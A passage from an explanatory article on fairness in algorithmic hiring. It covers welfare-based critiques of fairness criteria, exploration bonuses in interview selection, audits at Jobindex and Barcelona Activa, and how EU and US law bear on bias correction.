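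Demographic parity avoids this criticism because it ignores profitability, but Kasy points out that equal treatment does not produce equal welfare. Suppose men earn 100 and women 85, and a promotion adds 20 to anyone's pay. Promoting half of each group raises the average to 110 for men and 95 for women, so the gap is still 15. Closing it through promotions alone would require, for example, promoting 10% of men and 85% of women, which would bring both averages to 102, but it would be simpler to pay women properly in their present jobs.

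His alternative is to estimate how each possible decision would affect people's welfare and add up the effects, giving more weight to gains for people who are worse off. For instance, if welfare rises with the logarithm of pay, a raise of 5 is worth about 17% more to someone earning 85 than to someone earning 100. An analyst would use past data to estimate how similar people fare with and without a promotion, then calculate the total for any proposed policy. The total can also include the decision-maker's profits, with whatever weight society thinks they deserve.

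This is a better guide than a static criterion when the effects are known, as in the lending example, but it is much harder to apply when they aren't. People also have to agree on what welfare is and how much extra weight the worse-off should get. Kasy's calculation assumes that a decision about one person does not affect anybody else, which excludes Hu and Chen's mechanism, in which one worker's success helps the rest of the group. An analyst using the simple version could therefore undervalue the policies that break a feedback loop.

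Kasy still thinks bias is worth studying, as one of the mechanisms that produce unequal welfare and a place to intervene. The fairness criteria are worth keeping for other reasons too. An auditor can check whether a firm promotes men and women at equal rates this year, but the effect on their lives may take a decade to appear. A firm that controls the estimate of later effects could also abuse it, for example by refusing loans to a disadvantaged group and saying this is for the applicants' own good. And an employer arguably owes a woman equal pay for equal work now, whatever the effect on her later career.

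In *The Long Arc of Fairness*, Schwöbel and Remmers (2022) propose keeping the criteria but requiring anyone who uses one to state its ethical goal and model its later effects. They discuss European efforts to get more women onto company boards, including quotas. Under their approach, a government would have to say whether a quota is meant to give today's candidates a fair chance or to change who becomes a candidate in future. A quota with the second aim could meet its target every year and still fail if the number of women qualified for a board seat never grew.

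## Gathering evidence the loop would not produce

A firm has no job performance records for the kinds of people it never hires, and no fairness criterion can supply them. To learn how well such people work, the firm has to interview or hire some of them. It can also replace a label it distrusts, have people check the model's choices, and keep measuring its results for years. The law encourages some of these measures and restricts others.

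### Choosing people in order to learn about them

A gambler facing a row of slot machines has to divide his coins between the one that has paid best so far and others he has barely tried. Statisticians call this a bandit problem. Playing the machine that has paid best is called exploitation, and trying the others is called exploration. A gambler who only exploits may never discover a better machine.

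In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) treated a firm's choice of whom to interview as the same problem. They studied 88,666 applications to a large American company from January 2016 to April 2019, for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants based on their online applications, and about 90% of interviews led to no hire. The researchers trained two models on the interviews from 2016 and 2017. Each model then selected as many people from the 39,947 later applications as the recruiters had.

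The standard model ranks applicants by the predicted chance that an interview would end in a hire. The exploring model adds a bonus for applicants whose features are rare in the training data. With a single yes-or-no feature, the bonus for someone who has it is

bonus = 1.96 × √((1 − *p*) / *n*)

where *n* is the number of past interviewees with the feature and *p* is their share of all past interviewees. Suppose 100 of 10,000 past interviewees had a career break. An applicant with a break gets a bonus of 19.5 percentage points, and one without gets 0.2. If their predicted chances of being hired are 10% and 25%, their scores are 29.5 and 25.2, so the firm interviews the applicant with the break. After 400 more interviews with such people, their bonus falls to 8.6 points. Unless those interviews went well enough to raise the prediction, the model goes back to preferring the other applicant.

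The bonus in the study covered all features at once, including education, work history, race and gender. It made a large difference to who got an interview:

| | All applicants | Recruiters' choices | Standard model | Exploring model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic | 13% | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Asian | 58% | 57% | 56% | 43% |
| White | 29% | 34% | 40% | 33% |
| Women | 34% | 34% | 41% | 38% |
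| Interviews that end in a hire | – | 10% | 32% | 27% |

Both models chose applicants the firm was more likely to hire. The standard model cut the share of interviews going to Black and Hispanic applicants by more than half, while the exploring model more than doubled it.

Li and colleagues also tried a quota that made the standard model's choices match the racial make-up of each batch of about 100 applicants. Only about 10% of those choices would have ended in a hire. The quota forced the model to pick about one Black or Hispanic applicant from every batch, whereas the exploring model could pick several from a strong batch and none from a weak one. A quota applied over a whole year might have done better.

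### Estimating interviews that never happened

Many of the people the models chose had never been interviewed, so nobody knew whether the firm would have hired them. Li and colleagues addressed this selective labels problem in three ways.

They began with people the firm had interviewed. They compared the exploring model's ranking of these people with a ranking that imitated the recruiters, and took the top half of each. The firm had hired 16.6% of the people who were only in the model's top half, and 6.3% of those who were only in the imitation's.

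The figures of 27% and 32% come from reweighting the interviewees to represent similar applicants who got no interview. This relies on the usual assumption that recruiters did not use unrecorded information. The assumption is plausible here because recruiters never met the applicants, and the software reduced most applications to a fixed set of facts.

The third method relied on the firm's random assignment of applicants to recruiters, some of whom were much more lenient than others. Applicants whom strict recruiters let through did no better at interview than those let through by lenient ones, which suggests that recruiters could not spot hidden weaknesses. The researchers then looked at borderline applicants, who got an interview only because they were assigned to a lenient recruiter. The firm hired 8.5% of those with high scores from the exploring model and 6.3% of those with low scores.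 That difference is well within the margin of error, so this method supports the assumption behind the reweighting better than it supports the size of the gain.

No firm has yet shown these results in live use. In the simulation, the exploring model could learn only from people whom the recruiters had also interviewed, and the researchers saw no sign of either model learning over the 16 months. So they ran another simulation, in which Black applicants steadily improved until the firm would have hired all of them. The exploring model detected the improvement much sooner than the standard model, which selected too few Black applicants for interviews to detect it. When the researchers instead made applicants from a minority group get worse, the exploring model selected far fewer of them for interviews.

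### Who bears the cost of exploring

At a 10% success rate, the recruiters' 2,275 interviews in the later period would have produced about 230 hires. The standard model would have needed about 710 interviews to produce the same number, and the exploring model about 840. Exploring would therefore take roughly 130 more interviews than the standard model, but over 1,400 fewer than the firm's current practice.

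Exploration also takes interviews away from some applicants. The Asian share of interviews fell from 57% to 43%, a loss of about 320 of the 2,275 interviews. Many of those applicants would have lost their place partly because the firm already knew a lot about people like them, which is a hard reason to accept. When Li and colleagues hid race, ethnicity and gender from the exploring model, the Asian share rose to 63% instead. With race hidden, Asian applicants no longer had a feature that was common in the data, and their education and work histories made them look unusual. The white share fell to 23%, and the Black and Hispanic share was 14%, still above the recruiters' figure.

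Exploration also carries some risk for the people a firm selects for it. An unsuccessful interview takes up an applicant's afternoon, but a loan that ends in default can harm a borrower for years. A firm should therefore explore at the stage where it can learn something useful with the least risk to the people involved. A lender, for example, could try small loans before large ones.

Competition can also discourage exploration. Suppose trying out an unfamiliar kind of worker costs a firm $5, and what it learns is worth $2 to each of the ten firms that will hear about it. The information is worth $20 in total, but no firm gains by paying for it alone. This is an argument for a public subsidy or an agreement among employers to share the cost.

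### Checking a random sample

An exploring model mostly selects applicants whose prospects are uncertain but possibly good, so, unlike a random sample, its picks do not represent everyone the firm rejects. Suppose a firm rejects 10,000 applicants a year, interviews a random sample of 200 of them, and finds that 10 are good enough to hire. It can estimate that it overlooks about 500 good applicants a year, with a margin of error of about 300.

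Comparing groups takes a larger sample. If the 200 include 100 women and 100 men, and 8 of the women and 2 of the men are good enough, the difference is 6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6 points. Halving that margin would take four times as many interviews. The lottery is still useful because it can expose errors in the model's high-confidence predictions, which exploration may miss. It also supplies the missing outcomes an auditor needs to check equalised odds, much as occasional patrols in every area make the urn correction possible.

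A firm can also audit its decisions by repeating them, which is cheaper than trying out applicants. It draws a random sample of files, removes names and other clues to gender, and asks a second assessor to decide each case. If the second assessor reverses many more rejections of women than of men, the firm has evidence of a problem within weeks. This audit cannot reveal a mistake that both assessors make, such as undervaluing people with career breaks.

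### Replacing the label

Neither exploration nor a lottery helps much if the outcome itself is biased. Suppose men and women are equally good at a job, but the interview panel passes 20% of men and 10% of women. An exploring model that interviews more women will estimate the 10% rate more precisely without detecting the panel's bias. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their label, being hired, depends on managers' judgement, and interpret their results as showing that a model can better meet the firm's own standards. They had performance ratings or promotion records for only a few hundred employees, and found no sign in them that recruiters were passing over applicants who were likely to be hired in favour of ones who would do the job better.

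In the pay example, the employer could replace past pay as the label with scores on a work sample, a standard task taken from the job. The assessors would not know whose work they were scoring. Since men and women do equal work, both groups would average 100, and a model trained on those scores would predict 100 for a woman even if it had access to gender.

The employer does not need to test everyone. If individual scores vary by about 10 points through luck, the average for 100 women will typically be within a point or two of the truth, while the payroll records every woman as 15 points too low. Employers can also base offers on work samples where a salary-history ban stops them from asking about previous pay.

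A badly chosen work sample can introduce its own label bias. A six-hour take-home task favours people without small children, and a task based on work that managers usually give to men favours men. The employer can reduce these problems by paying people for their time, keeping the task short and having people from different parts of the firm choose it. But even a perfect test measures only what people can do now, so its scores will reflect any training that women missed.

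### Human review

Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, compared recruiters, software and the two together at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Recruiters there search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact people who might suit a vacancy. Since 2023 they have first seen a list of 100 recommended candidates, which they can use or skip. The search results hide names, photos and gender.

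The data cover 58,765 vacancies between April 2023 and July 2025. The researchers divided the share of women in the database whom recruiters contacted by the share of men, so a ratio of 1 means equal rates:

| | Ratio of women's contact rate to men's |
|---|---|
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
| Software alone, if Jobindex had contacted its top choices automatically | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who used the list | 0.85 |
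| Candidates these recruiters took from the list | 0.79 |
| Candidates they found in their own searches afterwards | 0.88 |

The ratio also rose as recruiters looked more closely. Among recruiters who skipped the list, it was 0.69 for the CVs that appeared on their screens and 0.81 for the people they contacted.

Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and software together are fairer than either alone. But recruiters chose when to use the list, often based on the industry and how hard the vacancy looked to fill, so the two sets of vacancies may differ. The software's top choices had a ratio of 0.71 on vacancies where recruiters used the list, which implies about 0.68 on vacancies where they didn't. So the kind of vacancy could explain much of the difference between 0.81 and 0.85. The improvement from 0.71 to 0.79 is better evidence for human review, because it compares the software's top choices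 with what recruiters took from the list for the same vacancies.

The ratio does not measure discrimination directly either, because it compares recruiters' choices with the whole database. Many vacancies for electricians would lower it even if recruiters were fair. The researchers also calculated ratios within 87 job categories, and men had the higher contact rate in 85% of them. The exceptions included executive management, where the ratio was 1.39. In childcare, where 64% of the CVs are women's, it was 0.73.

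Human review helped less in the American health programme and in the experiment with a racially biased hiring AI. Jobindex's recruiters could search the database themselves and add people the software's list had left out, which is impossible for a reviewer who can only approve or strike out names. Better software may also make reviewers less careful. Kaya and Bogers cite an experiment in which experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced ones when the AI was better.

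### Five years at an employment agency

An organisation that checks its results only once can easily get a misleading answer. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) reports an audit of Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency, which also matches job seekers with employers. Its staff search for candidates on the commercial platform TalentClue and draw up shortlists. The audit covered about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy, from September 2017 to September 2022.

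Overall, the agency looked fair. Women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. The shortlists looked different once the audit separated vacancies by pay and hours:

| Vacancies | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under €15,000 a year | 9.5% | 9.4% | 1.01 |
| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.4% | 9.5% | 0.79 |
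| Over €24,000 | 6.7% | 8.1% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.1% | 11.7% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.0% | 11.9% | 0.76 |

Women did as well as men only for the lowest-paid and part-time jobs. The agency also matched women with vacancies whose minimum salary was €1,147 lower on average than men's, and women were behind men in 15 of 20 sectors. If these women take the jobs, the next payroll data will show them earning less.

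The results also changed over time. In 2017 the agency shortlisted men at a rate about 6.5 percentage points higher than women, but by 2022 the gap was under 1.3 points. Over the same period, the overall shortlisting rate halved from about 18% to 9%. Halving both rates would by itself have reduced the gap only to about 3.3 points, so women's relative position did improve. The change happened without any documented retraining or deliberate reform, and an auditor who examined only 2017 or only 2022 would have missed it.

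Galdón-Clavell, whose firm Eticas carries out such audits, recommends continuous monitoring as well as periodic audits. The data support this, but they also show that monitoring can explain little if an organisation keeps poor records. A quarter of the entries did not record gender, and none included qualifications or work experience. The agency kept no record of the search terms its staff used, did not know how TalentClue ranked people, and did not routinely learn what happened after it sent a shortlist to an employer. The audit therefore could not determine whether the gaps came from the candidates, the platform or the staff. The same person can also appear in many pairings, so the significance tests overstate how certain the results are.

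The data included no candidates aged 55 and over, although people that age make up 15.6% of the city's workforce. The platform may have excluded them, or somebody may have removed them when preparing the data.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, classes systems used in employment as high-risk. Article 15(4), as published on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that keep learning "after being placed on the market or put into service". Developers must remove the risk that biased outputs will affect later inputs, or reduce it as far as they can, and must take suitable measures against any such loops.

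This describes the pay example well if the model updates itself from each new payroll. It less clearly covers a firm that trains a model once, uses it for a year and then buys a new one trained on the resulting payroll, although the loop is the same. Article 10 of the Act helps here because it requires developers of high-risk systems to look for harmful biases in their training data and correct them.

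The high-risk rules were due to apply to employment systems from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027. The official text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also exempts systems already on the market by then unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private employer could therefore buy a hiring tool in November 2027 and use it for years outside these rules, though equal-treatment and data protection law would still apply.

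The amendment also changed the rules on sensitive data. Checking for racial bias requires knowing people's race, but EU data protection law tightly restricts the use of "special categories" of data, which include ethnicity and health. The new Article 4a lets a developer of a high-risk system use these data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. The developer must protect the data, keep other parties from accessing them, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

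The previous version covered only developers of high-risk systems, but the amendment extends the permission to organisations that use those systems and to developers and users of other AI. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains in its preamble that harmful biases can also result from what users do. The amendment does not require anyone to look for bias, and its ban on access by other parties could make it harder to use an outside auditor.

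Gender is not one of the special categories, so an employer can usually compare men's and women's pay without this exception, provided it has recorded gender. Jobindex stopped asking for gender in 2021 so that recruiters could not take it into account, and Kaya and Bogers had to infer it from first names for many candidates.

### What American law prevents

In American employment law, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act restricts both disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, and disparate impact, which means using a neutral-looking practice that harms one group more than another without sufficient justification. A remedy for disparate impact can itself be disparate treatment.

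Separate thresholds are the clearest case. Suppose an employer promotes men who score at least 70 and women who score at least 65, to equalise true positive rates. A man who scores 67 misses a promotion that a woman with the same score gets, solely because of his sex. Since 1991, Title VII has expressly forbidden employers to "use different cutoff scores" on employment-related tests according to race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A court might have to decide whether a model's score counts as such a test, but the general ban on disparate treatment would apply either way.

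Good intentions are not a sufficient defence. New Haven discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that an employer taking such a race-based step needs strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact, not merely a fear of a claim.

An exploring model that bases its bonus partly on race or gender carries a similar legal risk. The version without race and gender data is safer, and it still selected more Black and Hispanic applicants for interviews than the recruiters did. A work sample or a lottery among rejected applicants is safer still, because the employer applies the same rule to everyone.

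Title VII's rules on disparate impact give employers a reason to look for such measures. Once workers show that a practice causes a disparity, the employer must prove that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. Even if it does, the workers can win by identifying an effective alternative that causes less disparity and that the employer refuses to adopt. A work sample that predicted performance as well as a model trained on past pay could be such an alternative.

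Federal enforcement has weakened, however. On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and directed agencies to give its enforcement low priority. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so workers can still sue under Title VII. But they have to find the disparity themselves, which is difficult when only the employer and its supplier have the data.

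New York City has tried to make the data public through Local Law 144, which has required annual bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. Galdón-Clavell cites a study of 391 employers in which only 5% had posted an audit, and 96% of the posted audits reported ratios above the four-fifths benchmark. Those results are weak evidence about the other employers, since a firm with a bad ratio has good reason not to publish evidence that applicants could use against it.
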